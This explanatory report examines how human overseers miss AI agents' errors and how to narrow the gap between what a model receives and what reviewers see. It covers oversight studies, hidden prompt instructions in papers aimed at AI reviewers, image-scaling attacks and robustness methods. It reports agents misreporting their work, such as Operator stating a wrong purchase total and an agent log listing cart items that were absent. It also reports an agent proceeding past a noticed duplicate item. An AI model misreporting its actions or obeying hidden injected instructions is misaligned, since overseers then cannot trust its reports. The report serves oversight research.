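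These cases do not show how often models use information their reviewers cannot see, because they became known when somebody had a reason to search: a journalist with a story, a security company testing products, or researchers trying to explain a difference in error rates. There is no comparable list of cases where a model used such information and nobody searched, or where the person and the model had different inputs but it did not matter.

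ICML comes closest to a systematic count, since its organisers marked every paper. But their 1% figure is the share of reviews in which they caught someone breaking a rule about AI. It does not measure how often authors' hidden instructions changed a verdict. To estimate that, researchers would need to have AI systems review a random sample of papers, each with and without any hidden text, and compare the results. For computer-use agents, investigators would need a random sample of ordinary decisions, with the exact model input saved for each, to check how often the difference between that input and the reviewer's screenshot affected what the agent did.

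## Studies of people overseeing AI agents

People miss many errors even when they can see them, so saving the exact model input would not guarantee that a reviewer catches an error. A perception gap adds to those misses. Its practical effect therefore depends on how well people catch an agent's errors when they can see the evidence. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured this.

A reviewer can miss an error because they did not look at the evidence, because they looked and misjudged it, or because the material they had did not show it. Looking and judging are separate steps. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), a study of AI-edited pictures, found that whether people's attention went to the edited area depended on its size, while whether they judged it correctly depended on how plausible the result was.

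Let $v$ be the share of errors visible in the reviewer's material, $l$ the share of those that the reviewer looks at, and $j$ the share of those that the reviewer judges correctly. The reviewer then catches a share

$$v \times l \times j$$

of all errors. Suppose a reviewer looks at 60% of visible errors and judges 90% of those correctly. If every error is visible, the reviewer catches 54%. If a perception gap hides a fifth of them, the figure falls to 43%. Closing the gap would bring it back to 54%, but the remaining 46% are failures of attention or judgment.

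### Web pages designed to mislead

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang and colleagues tested dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate people into choices against their interests. They built 16 practice websites that resembled popular shops, social networks and video services, and put one dark pattern in each.

Six agents tried the tasks first. Four were general language models that operated a browser through extra software: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two, Operator and Claude's computer-use agent, were products built for this kind of work. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the designs and pausing to ask the user about the other five. Claude's computer-use agent avoided ten, asked about four and fell for two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six.

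The agents often avoided manipulative designs by luck. GPT-4o, for example, avoided emotional manipulation on one page because it was choosing the first reasonably priced item. No agent mentioned the manipulation in its written reasoning in more than six of the 16 tasks.

The researchers then recruited 22 people. Each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it at work. Participants could pause a recording, approve Operator's actions by letting the recording continue, or object by skipping it. Nobody told them that the study was about manipulation.

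| Design | Operator on its own | People alone who avoided it | People supervising Operator who avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box ticked in advance | Asked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | Asked | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | Asked | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | Asked | 40% | 25% |
| Important information in disguise | Asked | 20% | 33% |
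| Bait and switch | Avoided | 70% | 92% |
| Extra item slipped into the cart | Avoided | 70% | 100% |
| Layout that favours one option | Avoided | 91% | 100% |
| Emotional wording or images | Avoided | 83% | 100% |
| Repeated interruptions | Avoided | 83% | 100% |
| Claims of scarcity or popularity | Avoided | 91% | 100% |
| Claims about what other people chose | Avoided | 100% | 91% |
| Needless extra steps | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
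| Too many options | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
| False deadline | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Shaming | Avoided | 100% | 100% |

People avoided an average of 72% of the 16 designs when working alone and 85% when supervising. They avoided ten of the designs more often when supervising, four equally often and two less often. The paper's text reports an improvement on 14, which seems to include the ties. Each percentage for a single design comes from only about 11 people, so the fall from 40% to 25% on registration is the difference between four people out of ten and three out of twelve.

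Much of the gain may be due to Operator rather than its supervisors. If the recordings showed what Operator had done in the earlier test, then for 11 designs the supervisor only had to let it continue. The five designs where Operator stopped at the right moment and handed over the decision are a better test of human judgment. On those, people avoided the manipulation 33% of the time when alone and still only 54% of the time when supervising.

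Supervisors also did well partly by being cautious. They often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Ending the task counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they had not recognised it.

#### Narrowed attention and workload

Tang and colleagues found that supervisors tended to look only at what the agent was doing. People said they had noticed no manipulation 66% of the time when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. The difference is small, but the interviews support the finding. Four people had looked only at the product Operator chose. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." One accepted Operator's choice of bin bags and noticed that they might be too small only after returning to the website later.

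Interviews also provided evidence on workload. The screen showed Operator's plan in text on one side and its actions on the other. Eight people described switching between the two and often missing actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, which left them less attention for the page.

Supervisors may have missed some problems because the relevant information never appeared on screen. A person can't scroll the page in a recording, so supervisors couldn't see any terms that Operator never scrolled to. The study doesn't separate these cases from those where the information was on screen and the person overlooked it.

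People and agents struggled with many of the same designs, but for different reasons. People skimmed for whatever stood out and followed habits, such as assuming that a website requires an account. Agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. When a site slipped a duplicate item into the cart, 70% of people working alone noticed and corrected it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noticed it but went on to checkout.

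### Long records of an agent's work

People often return to an agent after it has finished and must judge the result from its *trace*, a record of its plan, actions, explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web and lets the user intervene.

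In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Among the attempts that finished, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten collections of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

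In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short summary with linked evidence, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Some of the agent's screenshots showed a page that had not finished loading, or left out text that the agent had read further down, so the researchers manually took new screenshots to show participants what the agent had used.

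Participants still missed many errors. They correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, which may partly explain these differences. The most common reason participants gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because an agent can open the right page and still misread a number on it.

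The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that linked a checklist to the relevant steps and screenshots. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the small improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When people found an error, their average time fell from 271 seconds with the ordinary trace to 230 with the new interface.

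It also raised people's average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, though the size of the increase is very uncertain because there were so few cases. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed. They had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so requirements that the agent wrongly reported meeting also got ticks.

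These results may be better than everyday reviewing would produce. In the third study, participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not put in that much effort in ordinary life.

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded more precisely where reviewing goes wrong. They gave each of 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a *silent defect* that the tests did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

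In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Participants could find the defect by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should bring the total to zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. For the other 43, the researchers traced how far the participant had got.

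| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Ran only general checks, such as repeating the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked specific requirements, but not the one with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect. Most had checked something else. These 34 may include some people who read the faulty line and misjudged it, because a log of actions doesn't record what people were thinking.

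Participants were usually confident about the code they had failed to fix. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not, so a manager would learn very little by asking reviewers how sure they were. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

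Skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Success rates varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% would probably change with a different set of defects.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task with failing tests, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive. If the pattern holds more generally, people reviewing a fairly reliable agent would probably miss many of its errors, because most will come after a run of correct work.

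### What overseers do at work

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at the researchers' company. The developers set limits in advance, such as a list of files the agent must not delete, and agreed plans with the agent. But they rarely watched it work, and did most of their checking afterwards. One reason may be that they gave their agents small tasks, which the agents finished quickly.

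Some reviewed very carefully, and one read and approved every line of important code. Many relied on shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

The experiments found problems with each of the first three. People accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, silent defects passed the tests, and the misleading web pages deceived people who skimmed. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although models often make the same mistakes.

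Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since reading everything would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put more blame on the way companies design agents. They argue that agents produce far more material than a person can follow, and that people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They also cite evidence that people's skills fade as they rely on automation, which would leave long-serving overseers less able to step in. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, many of them about older kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how quickly any of this happens with current agents.

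According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Article 14 doesn't specifically require that overseers can see the model's input. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance.

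### The missing experiment

The studies tell us much more about errors that people overlook than about errors they had no way to see.

| Study | Did not look | Looked and misjudged | Could not have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Some evidence from interviews | Some evidence from interviews | Possible, but not measured separately |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Some evidence from participants' comments | Some evidence from participants' reasons | Removed by hand in the second study |
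| Dissanayake and colleagues | Measured from a log of each person's checks | Measured when a check revealed the defect | Ruled out, because participants had all the code |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | Described by developers, not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

None of these studies varied the perception gap to see how it affects people reviewing an agent. A search of arXiv found no other experiment that did, though one may exist in a journal not covered there. So nobody can yet say how many of an agent's errors reviewers miss because of the gap rather than because of inattention or poor judgment.

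An experiment to measure this would need three kinds of case:

- the reviewer's screenshot and the model input both show the detail that decides whether the action is right;
- only the screenshot shows it, for example because resizing erased a minus sign;
- only the model input shows it, for example because the agent read a fee in the page code.

One group of reviewers would get the ordinary screenshot and another the exact model input. When both show the detail, the two groups should do about equally well, and their errors would show how much reviewers miss even when a detail is visible in both. The model input should help reviewers in the fee case but hurt them in the minus-sign case, where they would see "$13" just as the model did and have no reason to object. The researchers should also ask reviewers why the agent acted as it did, because someone with the model input might fail to stop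 the mistake but explain it correctly once they learned of it.

Researchers can write the agent's actions themselves to control which detail appears where. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) did this by asking people to judge an AI system's detection of people in railway scenes, using results that the researchers had made up entirely by hand. The disadvantage is that invented errors don't show how often real agents make them.

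Eye tracking could show whether a reviewer looked at the decisive spot. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded gaze, but general measures, such as how often the eyes paused, did not reliably distinguish success from failure. The new experiment would need to record whether reviewers looked at the particular price or button. After each decision, reviewers would report what that spot said, to identify those who looked but misread it. A separate group would be told exactly where to look. If this group could not see the detail, the other reviewers could not have seen it either. For very faint alterations, this group would need enough trials to rule out guessing, since people can respond slightly to adversarial changes they don't consciously notice.

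Half of the agent's actions should be correct. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If $H$ is the share of wrong actions that reviewers stop and $F$ the share of correct actions that they stop, a standard measure of how well they tell the two apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who stops 60% of wrong actions and 10% of correct ones has a $d'$ of about 1.5. So does one who stops 80% of wrong actions and 24% of correct ones. The second reviewer catches more errors by being more suspicious, not by seeing better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a change of this kind in language models acting as overseers. With longer records of an agent's work, they still caught nearly every error, all of which were visible on screen, but they wrongly rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct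 work.

The experiment would also have to be much larger than the existing ones. If the gap lowered the share of wrong actions that people catch from 55% to 45%, researchers would need about 390 independent judgments of wrong actions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study had 24 for each interface.

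## Tests of ways to bring machine and human perception closer

Developers can try to narrow the perception gap by giving the person and the model the same input, or by changing what the model learns to notice. If $x$ is the original file, $P$ the preprocessing, $M$ the model and $H$ the person, an ordinary review compares $H(x)$ with $M(P(x))$. Matching the input means showing the person the preprocessed file, which replaces $H(x)$ with $H(P(x))$. Retraining tries to make $M$ respond more like $H$ without changing the input.

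### Filtering, and detecting manipulation

Filtering an image before shrinking it prevents aliasing, but it lowered the accuracy of the classifiers Lohn tested by about 2 percentage points, probably because it blurs the image slightly. Filtering can also make resizing large images orders of magnitude slower.

Filtering also protects against images with a second picture hidden in them, but it doesn't reveal the attempt. Quiring and colleagues therefore developed methods to detect such manipulation by looking for regular traces in the image's frequencies or suspicious differences between pixels. When the manipulation replaced the whole picture, their best method caught every case with no false alarms. When it changed only a small area, the best method classified 89.8% of images correctly. Half the test images were unaltered, and it raised false alarms on 1.1% of those, so it must have caught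 about 81% of the manipulated ones.

The detector would be hard to use if manipulation is rare. If one screenshot in 10,000 had a small manipulated area, the detector would raise about 80 correct alarms and 10,700 false ones in a million screenshots. Requiring two out of three methods to agree eliminated false alarms in the test, but caught only 70% of the manipulated images. The frequency methods also failed against an attacker who knew about them, while the pixel comparisons still worked, so Quiring and colleagues recommend using both.

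None of this helps with a minus sign that is too small to survive resizing. Filtering removes it, and the detector has no manipulation to find. But one of the pixel comparisons, which shrinks an image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original, might help reviewing software mark places where ordinary resizing removed detail. Every sharp edge on the page would produce some difference, so the software would need a way to pick out the differences that matter.

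### Storing what the model received

A reviewer can't reliably recreate the model's input by resizing the saved file. In one of Lohn's examples, the hidden picture appeared only at the exact size the classifier used. A copy one pixel larger or smaller showed the original picture, with traces of the hidden one in the corners. The result also depends on the resizing software. In 2020, two widely used packages, TensorFlow and OpenCV, shrank images without filtering unless the developer turned filtering on, while Pillow shrank them in several steps.

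The simplest solution is for the developer to shrink each screenshot to a size the model accepts, save that copy and send it to the model. This works if the company that runs the model doesn't process the image further. If it does, only that company has the exact input, and it would have to return a copy or publish its procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it. A complete record would also include any zoomed regions, the page text, the prompt and, for video, the frames the model received and their times.

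Storing the model's inputs would take a modest amount of space. Recent Claude models receive a 4K screenshot as an image of 2576×1449 pixels, which takes up about 11 megabytes before compression. A task with 200 screenshots would need about 2.2 gigabytes, and much less after compression, because screenshots contain large areas of uniform colour. A developer could instead store the original file, the settings and the exact version of the resizing software, along with a short digital fingerprint of the model input to confirm later that a recreated copy is identical. Privacy may be a more serious problem than storage, since the record would contain every email and bank balance that appeared on the screen.

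The model input should appear beside the original screenshot so that the reviewer can notice a minus sign that the model never received. For text, the display would also have to point out differences that are invisible on screen, such as a Cyrillic letter in an English word.

### One plain form for documents

Developers can convert a document into a plain form before either the person or the model reads it. Software can extract all the text in the file, including text that a normal display hides, and show it to both. Or it can turn each page into an image and keep only the text visible there.

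Keeping only visible text would remove the hidden instructions that some researchers put in their manuscripts. It would also remove the phrases that conference organisers hid in papers to catch reviewers using AI, and a cancellation fee that appears only in a page's code. Extracting all the text keeps the fee and shows the reviewer the instructions, but the model still receives and may obey them. The reviewer may also misunderstand the hidden text, as Sören Auer did when a converted paper revealed the organisers' phrases.

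Both conversions discard information. A red warning box becomes an ordinary line of text, and a chart may disappear. If the software that reads text from the picture misses a minus sign, neither the reviewer nor the model gets it. This method makes their inputs more alike partly by taking information away from the reviewer, who still needs access to the original.

### Why a shared input is not enough

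If preprocessing makes two files identical, so that $P(x) = P(x')$, a person who looks at the model input can't distinguish them any better than the model can. Looking at the model input closes the preprocessing gap completely, but $H$ and $M$ may still respond differently to the same numbers.

Many of the experiments in earlier sections already gave people and models nearly the same input. People and networks received the same metamers, and radiologists looked at the same X-rays from which models could predict race. In the test of brief events in video, models usually failed even when people had confirmed that the sampled frames were sufficient. Better records would help an investigator rule out lost detail here, but they would not make the model detect the event.

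### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training tries to make the model ignore changes that people ignore. Bartoldson and colleagues used a standard version of it on small photographs, with a limit of ε = 8:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and add a small random change to each.
2. Calculate how each pixel affects the network's error, and move every pixel 2 brightness levels in the direction that increases the error.
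3. If a pixel is now more than 8 levels from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat the previous two steps until there have been ten rounds.
5. Adjust the network's weights so that it is more likely to give the altered pictures their original labels.
6. Start again with the next batch.

In mathematical form, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

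where $f_\theta$ is the network, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ measures the error and $\delta$ is the change to the picture. The inner part finds the most harmful change, and the outer part trains the network to withstand it.

An alteration of two brightness levels can reverse the faint pattern that distinguishes cats from dogs. During adversarial training, such alterations keep reversing the pattern, so it stops being a useful guide to the label. The network has to rely on something that the alterations can't reverse, such as the shape of an ear. The ten rounds make each training step take about nine times as much computation as usual.

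#### What it achieves and what it costs

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The table shows the most robust model for each of three image collections, next to the best accuracy of any model without robustness training.

| Image collection | ε | Robust model, altered pictures | Robust model, ordinary pictures | Best model without robustness training, ordinary pictures |
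|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

This is a large improvement in robustness. An ordinary ImageNet network in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, a 2026 comparison of robust models, got 76.5% of unaltered pictures right and none of the altered ones. But all the scores on altered pictures are upper limits, since a better attack can only find more mistakes. RobustBench notes that one such attack lowered the CIFAR-100 score from 44.78% to 42.25%, and *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* gives 58.9% for the top ImageNet model. The newest model in Bunzel's comparison is from 2024, and all of them are image classifiers, so the scores don't show how robust today's vision-language models are.

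The last column overstates how much accuracy robust models lose, because the best ordinary models they are compared with often have different designs and more training data. The robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than ordinary networks of the same design. New training methods recover a little of this loss. *Generalist++* (2025) raised one network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 64.0% to 65.5% without making it less robust.

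Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. The 30 robust ImageNet models averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 46.7% on altered ones. If their counterparts without robustness training get about 81.6% of unaltered pictures right and every altered one wrong, the robust models make fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 15% of pictures are altered. An agent that mostly reads harmless web pages would therefore make more mistakes with robustness training, though the training could still be worthwhile if mistakes caused by attackers are much more harmful than accidental ones.

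#### The limit suggested by scaling

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more data could solve the problem for CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures, and fitted the results with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $L$ is the error, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but $E$ stays the same. The researchers estimated that accuracy on altered pictures would level off at about 90%. Coming close to that would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

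That estimate is a long extrapolation, because their largest training run used around a billionth as much computing power. A better training method could also change the curve. The leaderboard's best score, 75.3%, is only 1.6 percentage points above the one Bartoldson and colleagues reached. But the leaderboard includes no models newer than 2024, so it can't show whether methods have improved since.

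Part of the limit comes from the test, because some alterations make a picture look like something else to people too. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed those pictures, their network's score rose from 73.7% to 79.5% and their estimate for people rose from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the gap stayed at about 17 percentage points.

#### What adversarial training leaves open

Adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise, but it can also teach the network to ignore small changes that matter. It also doesn't reliably make the network place category boundaries where people do. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 robust networks and found no significant relationship between how well a network resisted attacks and how often it agreed with people about pictures that robust networks classify differently.

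The researchers' explanation is that adversarial training controls a network's answers only in a small region around each training picture. An unfamiliar screen could easily fall outside those regions, where the training has no direct control.

Reznik and colleagues suggest using classifiers that learn what each category looks like, the kind that best matched people in Golan and colleagues' tests. Nobody has established whether this approach also works for larger photographs.

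### What randomized smoothing guarantees

*Randomized smoothing* makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Unlike adversarial training, it provides a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack, known or unknown, up to a certain size.

Let the noise in each pixel value follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. A small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the new copies could also have come from the original. If the total size of the change is $r$, the winning answer's probability is still at least

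$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The answer keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which gives the guaranteed radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.25$ (about 64 brightness levels) and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. A change of this size, spread evenly over a 224×224-pixel colour picture, would alter each value by only a fifth of a brightness level.

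Suppose a minus sign covers five pixels, each with three colour values. If the sign is black on a white page, erasing it is a change of size $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, far outside the guarantee. But if it is light grey, 20 levels darker than the page, erasing it is a change of about 0.30, inside the guarantee. The system will then provably give the same answer with and without the minus sign, although a person who looked closely could probably see the sign.

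The guarantee therefore ensures only that the answer stays the same, even if it is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found the same weakness in a model with a different kind of robustness guarantee.

The vote also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to run once for every noisy copy of a picture. The software estimates $p$ from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If a thousand copies all produce the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.62. A larger radius requires more noise or many more copies, and more noise hides more of the small text that an agent needs to read. The method also needs countable answers, such as which button to click, so it doesn't easily apply to a written summary.

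### Training on human judgments of similarity

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used people's judgments directly, whereas adversarial training and smoothing teach a model what to ignore without asking people what they see. They had noticed that image models often group closely related things sensibly, such as breeds of dog, but are much less systematic about broad categories. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

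The study's 2024 preprint describes the method in detail:

1. They started with an existing collection of judgments in which people had looked at three pictures of objects and chosen the odd one out. The collection covers 1,854 objects.
2. They took a large image model as a teacher and adjusted its output to predict these choices, including how uncertain people were.
3. The teacher sorted a much larger collection of photographs into groups. The researchers repeatedly drew two photographs from one group and one from another, and the teacher estimated which one people would pick as the odd one out.
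4. They trained other image models to reproduce the teacher's estimates, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

The estimates are probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a dog and a fish a similarity of 2, the dog and a lorry 1, and the fish and the lorry 0. The probability that people see the dog and the fish as the matching pair is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.67,$$

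so the lorry is the odd one out with a probability of 67%. Using probabilities teaches the model how close a decision is, as well as which answer is most popular.

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgments from 473 people to test the trained models. The table shows how often models chose the same odd one out as most people did. Random guessing would match the majority's choice a third of the time.

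| The three pictures | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model can score higher than the agreement among people because it only has to match the most popular answer, which individuals often don't give. The training also made the models' pattern of uncertainty more like people's. For broadly different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18 before the training.

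This didn't reduce the models' ordinary performance. When they learned new categories from one example of each, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that are unusually difficult for models.

The method's main weakness is that most of the "human" judgments come from the teacher, so any mistake the teacher makes about people passes to every model it trains. The training also tends to move pictures from the same category closer together in the model's representation. This is helpful if the pictures show two lizards, but a page offering "-$13" and a page offering "$13" also belong to the same category. The training gives the model no obvious reason to keep those pages apart, and could even make them harder to distinguish.

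### Learning to learn

Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, got some of the same benefits without training on human judgments. They suspected that people organise what they see flexibly because people constantly have to learn new tasks. An apple may matter to a painter for its colour and to a hungry person as food.

The researchers used another network's internal features to generate thousands of small tasks, each based on one concept, such as small animals or things made of fabric. A model saw a series of pictures and had to work out the concept from the feedback it received after each one. This is *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. The researchers kept four existing image encoders unchanged and trained a layer that reweights and combines the numbers they produce.

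The reweighted numbers predicted people's odd-one-out choices better for all four encoders. They also better predicted how people learned hidden categories from feedback, but in a similar task with rewards, they clearly improved predictions for only two of the four. Training on the same tasks usually helped less when it didn't require working out each concept from feedback, which supports the researchers' explanation.

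The new layer receives only the encoder's output, so it can make better use of the information the encoder kept, but it can't distinguish metamers, which are different inputs that produce the same encoder output. The models that Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained don't have this limit, because the training could change their earlier stages too.

#### Whether this would help an overseer

Google DeepMind, which employs several members of Muttenthaler's team, presents their method as a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems" (2025). The main results support part of that claim, since the models group objects more as people do and perform better on unfamiliar photographs. But the difficult photographs in the robustness test are natural images that models tend to get wrong, not pictures altered to mislead a model, so success on them is little evidence of resistance to adversarial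 examples. Demircan and colleagues evaluated their models on similarity judgments, learning tasks and brain scans, which don't test that resistance either.

Similarity judgments are also a poor substitute for a metamer test. They test a model only on pictures that people have chosen, whereas a metamer search looks for pictures the model can't tell apart. A model could match people's similarity judgments on every ordinary photograph and still classify static as a goldfinch. Researchers could check for this by generating metamers from the same model before and after training and asking people to name them.

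An oversight test would have to measure whether reviewers catch more of an agent's mistakes after the training. Better agreement about whether a lorry resembles a dog doesn't show that. The more human-like uncertainty is perhaps the most promising result for overseers, because an agent could ask for help when its uncertainty is high. But it would tend to ask about cases that people also find hard, where a reviewer would probably be careful anyway, and not to ask when it makes a mistake on a case that looks easy to both of them.

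### Should a model see as people do?

A more human-like model may work less well with a human reviewer. If it learns to overlook what people overlook, the reviewer can't catch the resulting errors. The model may also lose useful information that people can't see, such as a faint sign of disease in an X-ray. This is probably part of why networks lose accuracy in adversarial training, which discourages some patterns that predict the correct label well.

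Muttenthaler and colleagues accept much of this objection. In their preprint, they write that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions, and that perfect alignment with it may not always be desirable. They aim to learn from human knowledge without copying human imperfections. Their results give this approach some support, since the models became more human-like and also more accurate on most tasks. Penalizing changes to the original weights also helps the models keep abilities that the human judgments don't cover.

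This is a good reply to the claim that human-like models must be less capable, but it is less convincing about blind spots, because most of the tests use photographs that people can label easily. A model could improve on all of them while losing the ability to detect a signal that no person can see. Checking for that loss would require tasks whose correct answers don't come from human perception, such as reading X-rays of patients whose disease a biopsy later confirmed. If the retrained model still found early cases that radiologists had missed, it would have become more human-like while staying useful as a second reader.

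## Oversight that does not depend on seeing the same thing

A bank can decline a payment above a set limit without knowing what was on the payer's screen. Checks like this still work when a person and an agent get different information from the same input, but each depends on its own assumption.

### Limiting and checking what the agent does

Developers can restrict which actions an agent may take, favour steps that people can undo, and check the result afterwards. Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 but reported a total of $19.68. A card with a $25 limit would have stopped the purchase despite the wrong total, because the card company would have compared the limit with the shop's charge.

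This requires someone to specify in advance what the agent must not do or what the result should be, and then observe the outcome without relying on the agent's account. In the failed pizza order that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe, the participant trusted the agent's log, but a program that counted the items in the cart would have caught the mistake. Specifying the right result can be harder, because participants in that study often changed their minds during a task about what counted as correct.

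Permission limits matter because agents are easy to mislead. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that nine models completed 84% of ordinary tasks on average, but that deceptive visual material misled them in 55% of cases. More neutral instructions lowered that rate only to 51%. The benchmark recorded where a model would have clicked or what it wrote but didn't carry out the actions, so it doesn't show how many a permission limit would have blocked. There is little direct evidence on this for computer-use agents.

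Magentic-UI, the agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, needs the user's approval before it takes an irreversible action. Approval avoids the perception gap only if the request shows what the system carrying out the action is about to do, such as the payment service's own figure of $31.43, rather than the agent's reading of the page. Reversible actions help only if someone notices the error in time to undo it. If a shop allows cancellations for an hour, a reviewer who checks orders on Fridays will usually find mistakes too late to cancel.

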